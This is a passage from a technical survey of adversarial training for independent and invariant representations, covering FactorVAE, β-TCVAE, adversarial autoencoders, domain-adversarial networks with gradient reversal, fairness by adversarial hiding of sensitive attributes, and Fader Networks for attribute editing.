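| Synthetic, two nonlinear layers | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.917 | – | – |
| Speech, linear | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | 0.534 |
| Speech, post-nonlinear | 0.993 | 0.936 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.655 |

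FastICA already separated linear mixtures almost perfectly, so the adversarial method offered no improvement there. On post-nonlinear mixtures, the adversarial method with resampling did much better than FastICA. The specialised method, PNLMISEP, did slightly better than the adversarial method on the synthetic signals and worse on speech, but its speech score had a standard deviation of 0.047 across runs, larger than the 0.036 gap between the two methods.

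The main advantage over PNLMISEP is flexibility. Methods of that type must calculate the determinant of a matrix of derivatives for every data point, and they need as many measurements as sources. In the two-layer test, Brakel and Bengio used 24 measurements of six sources. Such a mixture can't always be undone, but the extra measurements make it more likely that it can. Even FastICA reached 0.917 on this test.

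### Choosing a model when the loss misleads

In a real separation problem the sources are unknown, so researchers can't use these correlations to choose the learning rate or network size. The usual substitute is the loss on held-out data. Brakel and Bengio found that the model with the lowest sum of adversarial and reconstruction losses on held-out data typically did not separate the signals well. For instance, if the discriminator diverges, the adversarial loss can become very low while the features remain dependent.

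Stability was a better criterion for choosing settings. They ran each setting five times from different random seeds, discarded the runs that diverged, and chose the setting whose held-out loss varied least between runs. The scores in the table come from models chosen this way. With resampling, the chosen setting's correlation was at most 0.016 below that of the best setting they tried. The criterion failed with the separate generator on synthetic post-nonlinear mixtures, where the chosen setting scored 0.710 and another scored 0.980.

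Brakel and Bengio suggest that good runs converge to similar solutions, while bad runs differ from one another. This is most plausible when the problem has only one solution, up to order and scale. A setting that failed the same way in every run would also look stable.

### FactorVAE

Kim and Mnih added a shuffling discriminator to a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder of a VAE outputs a normal distribution q(z|x) for each image x, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of it. Training maximises

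E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ),

averaged over the images. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pulls every q(z|x) towards p(z), a fixed normal distribution with independent components, called the prior. An earlier method, β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1, which tends to make the components correspond more closely to separate features of the image. It also makes the reconstructions worse.

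Splitting the penalty shows why. Inserting q(z), the distribution of representations over the whole data set, gives

E[log q(z|x)/p(z)] = E[log q(z|x)/q(z)] + E[log q(z)/p(z)] = I(x;z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ).

The last term pushes the representations as a whole towards a distribution with independent components. But I(x;z) is the information that the representation holds about the image, and β-VAE penalises that just as heavily. Kim and Mnih therefore left the VAE's own penalty at its normal weight and subtracted a separate term, γ·TC(z), where γ sets the pressure towards independence. They called the method FactorVAE. Each training step runs as follows:

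1. Encode a batch of images and sample one representation for each.
2. Keep the discriminator fixed, and update the encoder and decoder to maximise the VAE objective minus γ times the average of log D(z)/(1 − D(z)).
3. Encode a second batch, and permute each component separately across it.
4. Update the discriminator to classify the first batch as intact and the second as shuffled.

The main test used 737,280 images of simple white figures that vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. To score a model, Kim and Mnih fixed one of these factors, varied the others at random, and found the component that varied least relative to its usual spread. The score is how accurately that component's index identifies the fixed factor. With the best weight for each method, FactorVAE scored about 0.82 and β-VAE about 0.73, averaged over ten runs, and both had a reconstruction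 error of around 45.

FactorVAE's gain over β-VAE was uneven. Both methods found position and size but struggled with orientation, and neither could reliably capture shape, which takes only three discrete values. On a second set of images, coloured objects in a room, their best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). The best-scoring FactorVAE modelled the white shapes less well, with an estimated log-likelihood of −51.9, against −46.1 for the best-scoring β-VAE and −43.3 for a plain VAE.

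Kim and Mnih compared the discriminator's estimate with the true total correlation and found it consistently too low. The true value still fell throughout training, and fell further when γ was higher. The discriminator's gradient was therefore good enough to reduce the dependence, even though its output could not be used to measure how much was left.

### Why representations are easier than images

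Generative adversarial networks are notoriously unstable when trained on images. An image has thousands of pixels, and real and generated images often occupy regions of pixel space that don't overlap. A strong discriminator then separates them perfectly, which destabilizes training. Researchers either weaken the discriminator, for example by adding noise to its inputs, or replace it with a network that estimates a different kind of distance.

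FactorVAE's discriminator compares vectors with about ten components. Shuffling preserves each component's distribution, and the encoder's noise blurs the intact vectors, so the two sets overlap. Kim and Mnih found that training was stable with a large enough batch, and that 64 was enough for ten components. This let them use a strong discriminator with six layers of 1,000 units. Brakel and Bengio also did without a common fix for discriminators that separate the two sets too easily. They suspect the reason is that intact and shuffled features are already similar early in training, whereas an image generator's first outputs are noise.

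The advantage shrinks as the number of components grows. In *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, Yeats, Liu and Li (2023) trained discriminators to tell samples of a normal distribution from uniform noise, and used the density ratio to recover the normal density. This worked up to about eight dimensions. Beyond that, too few uniform samples landed near the normal ones for the discriminator to compare the two. Shuffled vectors lie closer to intact ones than uniform noise does to normal samples, so FactorVAE's limit may be different. But FactorVAE scored worse with 20 components than with ten on all four of the paper's measures of disentanglement, and a heavier penalty recovered most of the loss.

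Yeats and colleagues avoid the joint density by minimising a different quantity, dual total correlation:

DTC(z) = H(z) − Σⱼ H(zⱼ | all other components).

This too is zero only when the components are independent. For the three bits where any two determine the third, it equals 2 ln 2, twice the total correlation. An encoder can reduce it using only the distribution of each component given the others. Yeats and colleagues estimate each of these distributions with a separate small discriminator. The arrangement is much like Schmidhuber's predictors, but it captures the whole conditional distribution rather than only the mean. Their scores were nearly the same with 20 components as with 10. But the method needs one discriminator per component, and training was sensitive to the learning rate and the choice of optimiser.

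### Matching a fixed prior

*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) uses a discriminator on the representation without shuffling. It trains the discriminator to tell the encoder's outputs from samples of a prior chosen in advance. On each batch, the encoder and decoder first reduce the reconstruction error. Then the discriminator takes a step to separate the two kinds of sample, and the encoder takes a step to make its outputs look like samples from the prior.

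This method needs only samples from the prior, whereas a VAE needs a formula for the prior's density. For example, Makhzani and colleagues used it to arrange handwritten digits along a spiral sheet. If the prior has independent components, matching it perfectly makes the representation's components independent too. If the prior's components are dependent, as with the spiral, the encoder learns that dependence along with the prior's shape.

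Even a prior with independent components asks for more than independence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split the distance to such a prior into two parts:

KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) = TC(z) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) ).

The second part penalises each component whose distribution differs from the prior. For example, two independent components that are uniform with mean 0 and variance 1 have zero total correlation, but their divergence from a standard normal prior is 0.35 nats. The encoder would have to make both components normal to remove that divergence.

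Requiring the components to match a fixed prior can prevent source separation. Brakel and Bengio tried normal and uniform priors in place of resampling and could not separate the signals with either. Their sources included a square wave, which takes only two values, and a linear encoder cannot both recover such a signal and give it a normal distribution. The effect was milder on the images of white shapes, where Kim and Mnih found that adversarial autoencoders scored somewhat lower than FactorVAE. So did a version of FactorVAE that replaced the product of the components' own distributions with the prior.

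### Estimating total correlation without a discriminator

In FactorVAE, q(z) is a mixture of N normals, one for each image in the data set. In principle, the normals for a batch of images could approximate the full mixture and make the discriminator unnecessary. Kim and Mnih tried this, but even with batches of 10,000 images the estimated total correlation was negative, which the true value cannot be. The normals become narrow during training, so in ten dimensions they hardly overlap. A sampled vector then lies far from the normals of all the images in the batch, and its estimated density is almost zero.

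Chen and colleagues avoid this by always including the image that a vector came from. For a batch of M images, with zᵢ sampled from the encoder's distribution for image xᵢ, they estimate

log q(zᵢ) ≈ log [ (1/(NM)) Σⱼ q(zᵢ | xⱼ) ],

where j runs over the batch. They estimate the density of each component in the same way, and the difference gives the total correlation. Their method, β-TCVAE, has the same objective as FactorVAE but no second network to train or tune.

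The estimate of log q(z) is too low on average. If the encoder gave every image the same distribution, the estimate would be too low by ln N, or 13.5 nats for the 737,280 white shapes. A constant error wouldn't affect the gradient, but this one changes with how much the normals overlap. The formula, like FactorVAE's discriminator, is therefore more useful for training than for measuring the remaining dependence.

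In Chen and colleagues' tests on the same white shapes, β-TCVAE had the highest median score, and FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE. They used fully connected networks, while Kim and Mnih used convolutional ones, which suit images better. Chen and colleagues report that FactorVAE performs poorly with fully connected networks, even though they gave it twice as many training steps and tuned its weight over a wide range. So the comparison mainly shows that the discriminator makes the method more sensitive to the choice of network. β-TCVAE was also sensitive to starting conditions, and some of its runs scored poorly.

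This method averages densities, so it can't be used with an encoder that outputs a single vector for each input, like Brakel and Bengio's. Shuffling still works with such an encoder because it requires only samples.

### Later uses of the shuffling discriminator

*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (Wang and Yao, 2024) adds the shuffling discriminator to a generative adversarial network. Another network recovers the generator's inputs from each generated image, and the discriminator penalises dependence between the recovered values. On the white shapes, this model beat eight others on four of five measures and tied for first on the fifth. It scored 0.48, against 0.21 for FactorVAE, on the measure of how much better the best component predicts a factor than the second-best does. But Wang and Yao gave FactorVAE's total correlation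 term a weight of 6.4, while Kim and Mnih had their best results on these images with weights of 35 to 40, so the comparison probably understates what FactorVAE can do.

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) still uses the original design, applying it to tables of data with a discriminator almost the same size as Kim and Mnih's. Other researchers shuffle whole blocks of components when they want two parts of a representation to be independent of each other. Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), in *CLEAR*, list the density-ratio discriminator among the existing ways to separate the features that matter for a label from the rest. They prefer a penalty calculated directly from the labels, partly because it avoids training another network.

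*Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (Wang, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies the discriminator after decoding. The method splits the representations of two images into blocks, takes some blocks from each, and decodes the mixture. The discriminator learns to tell these recombined images from ones decoded from a single source, and the encoder and decoder learn to produce recombined images that it classifies as single-source. This penalises dependence between blocks only when it shows in the output, such as a shadow that doesn't fit the new lighting. It also moves adversarial training back to image space, where training is harder.

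To isolate the effect of the discriminator, Wang and colleagues built a synthetic test with three independent factors of two dimensions each. They scrambled the factors with a random linear map, kept the decoder fixed, and trained only a second linear map to unscramble them. The average correlation with the true factors rose from 0.60 to 0.76. Recombined samples became nearly as typical of the data as real ones. Their average squared distance from the centre of the data fell from 7.64 to 4.10, compared with 3.99 for real samples. The evidence that dependence fell is weaker. Total correlation dropped from 1.09 to 0.84, but the standard deviation over three runs was 0.32, and the measure detects only linear dependence.

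### Separating more sources than measurements

An encoder cannot simply undo a mixture that has fewer measurements than sources, because many combinations of sources fit the same measurements. *Half-AVAE* (Wei and Sun, 2025) therefore removes the encoder, treats the source signals themselves as the unknowns, and adjusts them directly so that the decoder can reproduce the measurements. A discriminator compares source values from the same moment with values shuffled across time, and training adjusts the signals until the discriminator can't tell the two apart.

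Wei and Sun tested the method on three synthetic signals. With as many measurements as sources, all the methods they compared recovered the signals, and theirs had no clear advantage. With fewer measurements, the results depended on extra terms in the loss, the main one encouraging the sources to vary at different speeds. The table gives the average error after scaling every signal to variance 1, so a flat line would score 1.

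| Method | Encoder | Discriminator | Error | Error with the additional terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-AVAE | yes | yes | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| Half-VAE | no | no | 0.582 | 0.576 |
| Half-AVAE | no | yes | 0.516 | 0.227 |

An error of 0.516 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.87 with the true signal, and 0.227 to roughly 0.97. Without the encoder, adding the discriminator alone reduced the error by 0.066, adding the new terms alone reduced it by 0.006, and adding both reduced it by 0.355. The discriminator does not use the order of events in time, so it cannot distinguish a slow signal from a fast one, and the new terms supply that information. The new terms also suit this test especially well, because Wei and Sun generated the three signals with different patterns of variation over time.

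## Hiding a named variable: domain-adversarial training

Shuffling gives a discriminator an artificial label to predict, intact or shuffled. If the data set already records the variable to hide, the discriminator can predict that variable directly. This approach became popular through domain adaptation, where the hidden variable is the data's source.

A domain is a distribution of inputs, such as computer-drawn house numbers or photographs of real ones. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a classifier is trained on labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled examples from a target domain, and has to work on the target. This is useful because a program can draw and label half a million digits, whereas people have to label photographs by hand. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues proposed training a representation from which a discriminator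 cannot tell the two domains apart. A classifier trained on source representations should then also work on target representations, since the two look alike.

### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, has three parts: the encoder (the "feature extractor" in the original paper), a label predictor that reads the representation and predicts the class, and a discriminator that reads the same representation and predicts the domain. Their parameters are θ_f, θ_y and θ_d, and the objective is

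E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_d(θ_f, θ_d),

where L_y is the label predictor's loss on source examples, L_d is the discriminator's loss on examples from both domains, and λ sets the pressure towards invariance. The encoder and label predictor minimise E, and the discriminator maximises it, which means minimising its own loss. The solution is a saddle point, where neither side can improve its result by changing its own parameters alone.

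With ideal networks, this resembles the objective H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z), where S is the domain. But the first term covers only the source domain, because the target data has no labels, and this difference causes most of the method's problems.

Standard training software minimises a single loss, and here the encoder and the discriminator need opposite signs. Ganin and colleagues solved this with a gradient reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the discriminator. On the forward pass it outputs its input unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by a negative number. The software can then add the two losses and minimise the sum. The discriminator gets its ordinary gradient, while the encoder gets the reversed one. The original definition multiplies by −1 and puts λ in the loss, but later papers usually put λ in the layer, as *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series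 Foundation Models* (2026) does:

forwards: R(z) = z; backwards: dR/dz = −λI.

Suppose the representation is a single number z, and the discriminator's probability for "target" is σ(2z), where σ is the logistic function. For a target example with z = 0.5, this probability is 0.73, and the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to z is −0.54. Ordinary gradient descent would raise z and make the domain easier to identify. With λ = 1, the gradient reversal layer passes back +0.54, so the encoder lowers z instead.

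In the same example, the probability at z = 3 is 0.998 and the gradient shrinks to −0.005, so the encoder gets the weakest signal where the domain is most obvious. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) suggests that this weakness is why gradient reversal worked less well inside a language model than alternating between training the classifier and changing the representation. Ganin and colleagues knew of the problem from generative adversarial networks and noted that the usual remedy, a different loss for the encoder's side, would also work for their method.

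They also introduced the adversarial pressure gradually. If p is the fraction of training completed, the encoder uses

λ_p = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1.

λ is 0 at the start of training, 0.46 after a tenth of it, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. The discriminator is unreliable early on, and this schedule keeps its noisy gradients from distorting the encoder. The discriminator's own updates use λ = 1 throughout. Each batch holds 128 images, half from each domain.

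### The original results

Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with a network trained only on the source, with an older method that aligns the main directions of variation in the two domains, and with a network trained on the target's true labels. The table gives accuracy on the target.

| Source → target | Source only | Subspace alignment | DANN | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → the same digits over photographs | 52.3% | 56.9% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
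| Synthetic numbers → street-view numbers | 86.7% | 86.4% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Street-view numbers → handwritten digits | 54.9% | 59.3% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic traffic signs → real signs | 79.0% | 81.7% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

DANN closed about 40% to 80% of the gap between the first and last columns. It failed in the opposite direction to the third row, from handwritten digits to street-view numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%, the same as without adaptation. Ganin and colleagues observed that a network trained on handwritten digits separates the two domains strongly from the start, while one trained on the more varied street-view images mixes them.

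They also tested a pretrained network, AlexNet, on photographs of office objects. DANN raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% on the hardest of three tasks, transferring from product pictures to webcam pictures. Source-only training already scored over 96% on transfer between webcam and SLR photographs, so there was little to gain.

The gains on text were much smaller. The networks were trained on reviews from one Amazon product category and tested on another, such as books and then kitchen appliances. Across twelve such pairs, DANN averages 76.3% accuracy, against 76.1% for the same network without the adversary. Ganin and colleagues report a probability of 0.87 that DANN is the better of the two, but the difference is too small to matter much in practice. On representations from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to repair corrupted inputs, DANN averages 81.3%, against 80.3% without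 the adversary.

Choosing λ is difficult when the target has no labels. For the review experiments, Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation. They trained a classifier, used it to label the target examples, trained a second classifier to adapt from those examples back to the source, and measured its error on held-out labelled source examples. If a setting of λ causes the first classifier to mix up the classes in the target, the second will usually have a high error on the source.

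### The bound behind the method

The theoretical case for DANN is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006. Let H be the family of classifiers under consideration, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target. Leaving out terms for finite sample size,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + β.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. (The literature writes it as ½d_HΔH.) β is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can reach. If h* is that classifier, the proof takes three steps:

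1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of D, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus D.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these gives the bound, with β = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

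Training the label predictor reduces ε_S. The adversary reduces D, because a pair of classifiers that disagrees much more often in one domain than in the other would be a good domain discriminator. Ganin and colleagues therefore say that the discriminator must be at least as expressive as the label predictor. To measure D after training, they fit a new discriminator and convert its error ε into a "proxy distance", 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 at chance and 2 for perfect discrimination. DANN lowered this distance on the review data, but the denoising autoencoder had raised it while also improving accuracy. This is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit, but it means that D alone is a poor guide to performance on the target.

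Nothing in the objective controls β, and calculating it would take target labels, which neither the label predictor nor the discriminator has. The encoder can make β large in the representation even when it was zero for the raw inputs. Researchers have nevertheless often assumed that it is negligible. In *Out-of-Distribution Representation Learning for Time Series Classification*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022) say the corresponding term in their own bound "is often neglected since it is small in reality". That may be true of the raw inputs, but the classifier works on the representation.

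### Perfect alignment with the classes swapped

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a case where this happens in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A classifier that labels only inputs between −½ and 1½ as positive makes no errors in either domain, so β is 0.

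If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can beat chance. But the source positives now occupy the upper half of the interval and the target positives the lower half. Whatever a classifier outputs at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 1, and β rises from 0 to 1. A classifier with no errors on the source is therefore wrong about every target example.

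An encoder that instead maps each target input x to 2 − x would have worked. The target is again uniform between 0 and 1, but its positives land in the upper half, where the source positives are. Both encoders get the same scores from the discriminator and the label predictor, but this one has a target error of 0% and the first has 100%. So the DANN objective does not favor the right encoder. In practice, any preference for it has to come from the architecture and the starting weights, for instance because similar images tend to get similar representations.

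*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies a related failure. An encoder may discard a feature because it differs between the domains. If the target labels depend on that feature but the source labels don't, the source error stays low, and the problem can't be detected without target labels.

### Different proportions of each class

It might be possible to avoid an encoder that happens to align the classes badly. Zhao and colleagues' second objection, which concerns domains with different proportions of each class, is harder to avoid because it applies to every encoder.

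Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, and the representation has exactly the same distribution in both domains. Any classifier that reads it then predicts "positive" for the same share q of examples in both. If a classifier calls a share q positive when the true share is r, it must be wrong on at least |q − r| of the examples. So

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4.

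A classifier that is perfect on the source has q = 0.5, so it is wrong on at least 40% of the target. As long as the alignment is exact, neither better training on the source nor a better encoder can lower this minimum.

The argument also gives the amount of misalignment a good representation needs here. If a classifier is always right, its output alone is enough to guess the domain with 70% accuracy, because guessing "target" for positives and "source" for negatives is right for 90% of target examples and 50% of source examples. An adversary at 50% accuracy would therefore be evidence that the representation has lost something the task needs.

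Zhao and colleagues state their theorem in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it also covers imperfect alignment. When alignment is exact, the two errors sum to at least half the divergence between the label distributions, measured in bits. For positive rates of 50% and 90%, this bound is only 0.07. Simply counting positives, a step in their proof, gives a much stronger bound of 0.4.

They looked for the effect in digit recognition, with three data sets whose class proportions differ. In four adaptation tasks, DANN's accuracy on the target rose in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the theory but doesn't establish the cause. Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar slight decline on the office photographs, and it became far worse when they switched off the discriminator. Some of the decline is presumably ordinary overfitting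 to the source.

### Aligning each class, and reweighting the source

One reply is to align the classes separately. The discriminator compares source positives with target positives, and source negatives with target negatives, instead of requiring the whole distribution of Z to match. The share of each class can then differ between domains without penalty. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls plain invariant methods "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and builds on this weaker condition, which it calls generalized label shift and under which the representation has the same distribution in both domains given the class.

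Reweighting the source examples makes the plain game compatible with that condition. In the example above, each source positive gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each source negative a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source is then 90% positive, like the target, so training against the discriminator no longer pushes the encoder to hide the difference.

The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which are unknown but can be estimated. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of positives and 20% of negatives as positive on held-out source data. If it labels 74% of target examples as positive, then the true share of positives π satisfies 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.74, which gives π = 0.9. This assumes that the 80% and 20% rates also hold on the target. They do under generalized label shift, but training is meant to produce that condition and may not have done so yet, so early estimates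 can be wrong.

Class-by-class alignment is similarly circular, since it needs target labels. The usual substitute is pseudo-labels, the classifier's own predictions on the target. In their survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning*, Zhang and Gao (2019) call class misalignment the main technical difficulty of adversarial adaptation. In *Self-Paced Collaborative and Adversarial Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) start with the pseudo-labels in which the classifier is most confident and gradually add harder ones. They also train only the upper layers of the network adversarially. In the lower layers, they reverse the sign of the adversarial objective to preserve domain-specific features, which should limit the loss of information that the target labels depend on.

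Neither reply solves the swapped example. Both of its domains are half positive, so every weight is 1. A classifier that is perfect on the source gives every target example the wrong pseudo-label, but these pseudo-labels are fully consistent with the alignment because the points it labels positive fill the upper half of the interval in both domains. Only outside information about the target, such as a few true labels, would reveal the error. Ganin and colleagues tried this on traffic signs, adding 430 labelled real images, and got their lowest error by using these together with the unlabelled ones.

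### Against well-tuned ordinary training

The original paper reports gains over one particular baseline. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tested how much remains when every method gets equal care. They built a test suite, DomainBed, and gave nine methods the same pretrained network and image augmentation, trying 20 random hyperparameter settings per test domain for each method. They ran everything three times on seven data sets, training 45,900 networks in total. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training on the pooled data with no attempt at invariance.

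Their task was domain generalisation, in which the methods get labelled data from several domains and none from the test domain. This takes away DANN's main advantage, its use of unlabelled target data. But it also removes the need for pseudo-labels, so class-by-class alignment can use true labels. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven data sets, for three ways of choosing the settings.

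| Method | Chosen on the training domains | Chosen by holding out one training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| DANN, aligned class by class | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Matching means and covariances | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |

DANN was slightly worse than ordinary training in every column, and aligning by class did not change that. Matching means and covariances directly, without a second network, also brought almost no benefit, so the adversary was not the specific cause. In the middle column, most of DANN's deficit comes from two datasets of artificially rotated or coloured digits, where its results varied widely between repetitions. With settings chosen on the training domains, DANN did better than ordinary training on two of the five real-image datasets and worse on the other three.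 Its largest deficit was 2.8 points, on the largest dataset.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that this does not refute earlier results. Larger networks and stronger augmentation had improved ordinary training, and further work might improve the competing methods too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also insist that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. This matters for DANN because λ controls how much class information the encoder discards.

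Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of muscle activity from 36 people, where ordinary training averaged 67.4% and DANN 66.9%. Their own method, whose last step is a DANN, reached 77.1%. It first searches for a division of the data into groups that differ as much as possible, rather than treating each group of people as a domain, and then hides that division. The method also differs in other ways, but the result suggests that an arbitrary domain label can be part of the problem.

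### Large pretrained models

A broad enough collection of training images already includes many of the domains that earlier researchers had to adapt their networks to. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, and the model can classify a picture by comparing it with a caption for each class, without any training on the task. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes a field organised largely around this ability. *PAS* (2026) cites evidence that the best pretraining beats the best domain adaptation methods even without access to the target domain.

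In the most direct test of DANN on such a model, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP with and without the adversary, and DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which keeps domain information in the representation and separates only the classification from it, did better than ordinary fine-tuning. But on the data sets furthest from the training data, every method that fine-tuned the whole model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning. One plausible explanation is that full fine-tuning damages general features that a small data set cannot rebuild, and that training the model to remove domain information adds to the damage. The paper also cites a reason to doubt that CLIP is inherently good at handling new domains. When other researchers retrained it on natural images alone, its advantage largely disappeared.

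Similarly, *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (October 2026) reports its clearest gains when the network learns from scratch. With pretrained weights and a single source domain, a standard image transformer scored higher than the adversarial method.

Adaptation can still help when pretrained features are available. *When Unsupervised Domain Adaptation meets One-class Anomaly Detection* (2025) trained a detector for unusual objects on synthetic images and tested it on real photographs. The detector scored 75.5%, compared with 72.1% for one built on CLIP's features, where chance is 50%. This result supports training for the specific shift, but not adversarial training in particular. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) lists the use of large pretrained models in adaptation as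 an area not yet fully investigated.

Gradient reversal is still common outside image classification. *Towards a Generalizable Speech Marker for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) applies it to HuBERT, a pretrained speech encoder, to hide which of four domains a recording belongs to. *Enhancing Generalization in Chain of Thought Reasoning for Smaller Models* (2025) uses it while training a small language model on a larger model's worked solutions, so that the small model's representations do not reveal which set of questions it is answering. *UniBERT* (2025) cites a variant called loss reversal, which raised the scores of Romanian language models by more than 10% over non-adversarial training. These models are far smaller than the best current ones, and general pretraining is least likely to have covered the domain shift in cases like a medical data set recorded in a handful of clinics.

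### The same game for fairness

Domain adaptation uses invariance to improve accuracy on the target domain, but in fairness invariance can be the goal itself. Edwards and Storkey, inspired by DANN, replaced the domain with a sensitive attribute S, such as gender. They measured a classifier's unfairness by its discrimination, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions.

The adversary limits this quantity. If the groups are equal in size, a classifier that gives positive predictions to 60% of one group and 40% of the other can also serve as a discriminator with 60% accuracy. So if no discriminator in a family exceeds 55%, no classifier in that family can have a discrimination above 10 points. This guarantee covers every later user of the representation, provided their classifiers belong to the family and its best discriminator really is that weak. One trained adversary's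 failure to exceed 55% doesn't prove that every other discriminator in the family would also fail.

Edwards and Storkey hid gender in census records of 45,222 people, where the task was to predict whether a person's income was over $50,000. They also used about 100,000 hospital records of diabetes patients, where the task was to predict readmission and the sensitive attribute was race, reduced to two values. They compared their method with an earlier one that represents each person by membership in a set of clusters chosen to be uninformative about S.

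To compare the methods across the whole trade-off, they scored each model by

accuracy − t × discrimination,

where t is the price of unfairness. For illustration, take a model with 85% accuracy and 18 points of discrimination, and another with 82% and 3 points. At t = 0 the first wins. At t = 1 the scores are 67 and 79, and the second wins easily. The two are level at t = 0.2, where the 3 points of lost accuracy exactly pay for the 15 points of reduced discrimination.

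Edwards and Storkey used validation data to choose the best of 100 random settings for each method at many values of t between 0 and 3, and repeated this on five splits of the data. The adversarial method had the higher score at every t on both data sets. The difference was statistically significant at most values of t on the census data, and up to a t of about 2 on the hospital data. The selected model changed at only a few values of t, so a user would not need to set t, the penalty for unfairness, very precisely. On the census data, giving the adversary more weight relative to the income predictor lowered discrimination roughly linearly, until extra weight had little effect.

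Label shift limits accuracy here as well. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have high incomes, a classifier with equal positive rates must have error rates in the two groups that sum to at least 20 percentage points. For domain adaptation this is a defect, because the designer only wants accuracy. Someone who requires equal rates has already accepted some loss of accuracy, perhaps because the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination. For them, the objection to DANN becomes a lower bound on the error that equal rates require.

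Edwards and Storkey also applied the adversarial game to a network's output instead of its internal representation. They printed text over half of 10,168 face photographs and trained an autoencoder to produce images from which an adversary could not detect whether the original had contained text. The autoencoder learned to replace the text plausibly, although zooming in revealed flaws. Training required only separate sets of photographs with and without text, with no photograph appearing in both, just as DANN needs no matching pairs of source and target images.

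## Separating an attribute from everything else

Domain adaptation and fair classification discard the named variable S, but someone editing a photograph needs to keep S and be able to change it. In one design, an adversary trains the encoder to leave S out of its code Z, and the decoder reconstructs the input X from both Z and the true value of S. Since Z lacks S, the decoder must use the supplied value to reconstruct X accurately. After training, a user can supply a different value to edit the photograph. A 2026 method for concept erasure also uses a conditional autoencoder.

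Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, used this design to edit photographs of celebrities. A portrait of a man without glasses passes through the networks like this:

1. Encoding: the encoder reduces the 256 × 256 image to 2,048 numbers. These should describe his face, his pose and the background, but not whether he wears glasses.
2. Reconstruction: every layer of the decoder receives two extra numbers, say [1, 0] for "no glasses". The loss is the squared difference between the decoder's output and the original photograph.
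3. Editing: the decoder receives the same 2,048 numbers with [0, 1] instead, and draws the same man with glasses.

The method never requires a photograph of this man wearing glasses. The user can also choose values between the two extremes, like moving a fader on a mixing desk. Without the adversary, Z already encodes whether the person is wearing glasses, so the decoder learns to ignore the extra numbers and changing them has no effect.

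### An adversary that reads the code

The encoder and decoder of a Fader Network minimise

reconstruction error − λ log P(1 − s | Z),

where P is the discriminator's probability and 1 − s is the wrong value of a binary attribute. This avoids the weak gradients of gradient reversal. In the earlier one-number example, where the discriminator gave the true domain a probability of 0.998, the reversed gradient was only 0.005. Rewarding the wrong answer gives a gradient of about 2, so the encoder gets its strongest signal where the attribute is most obvious.

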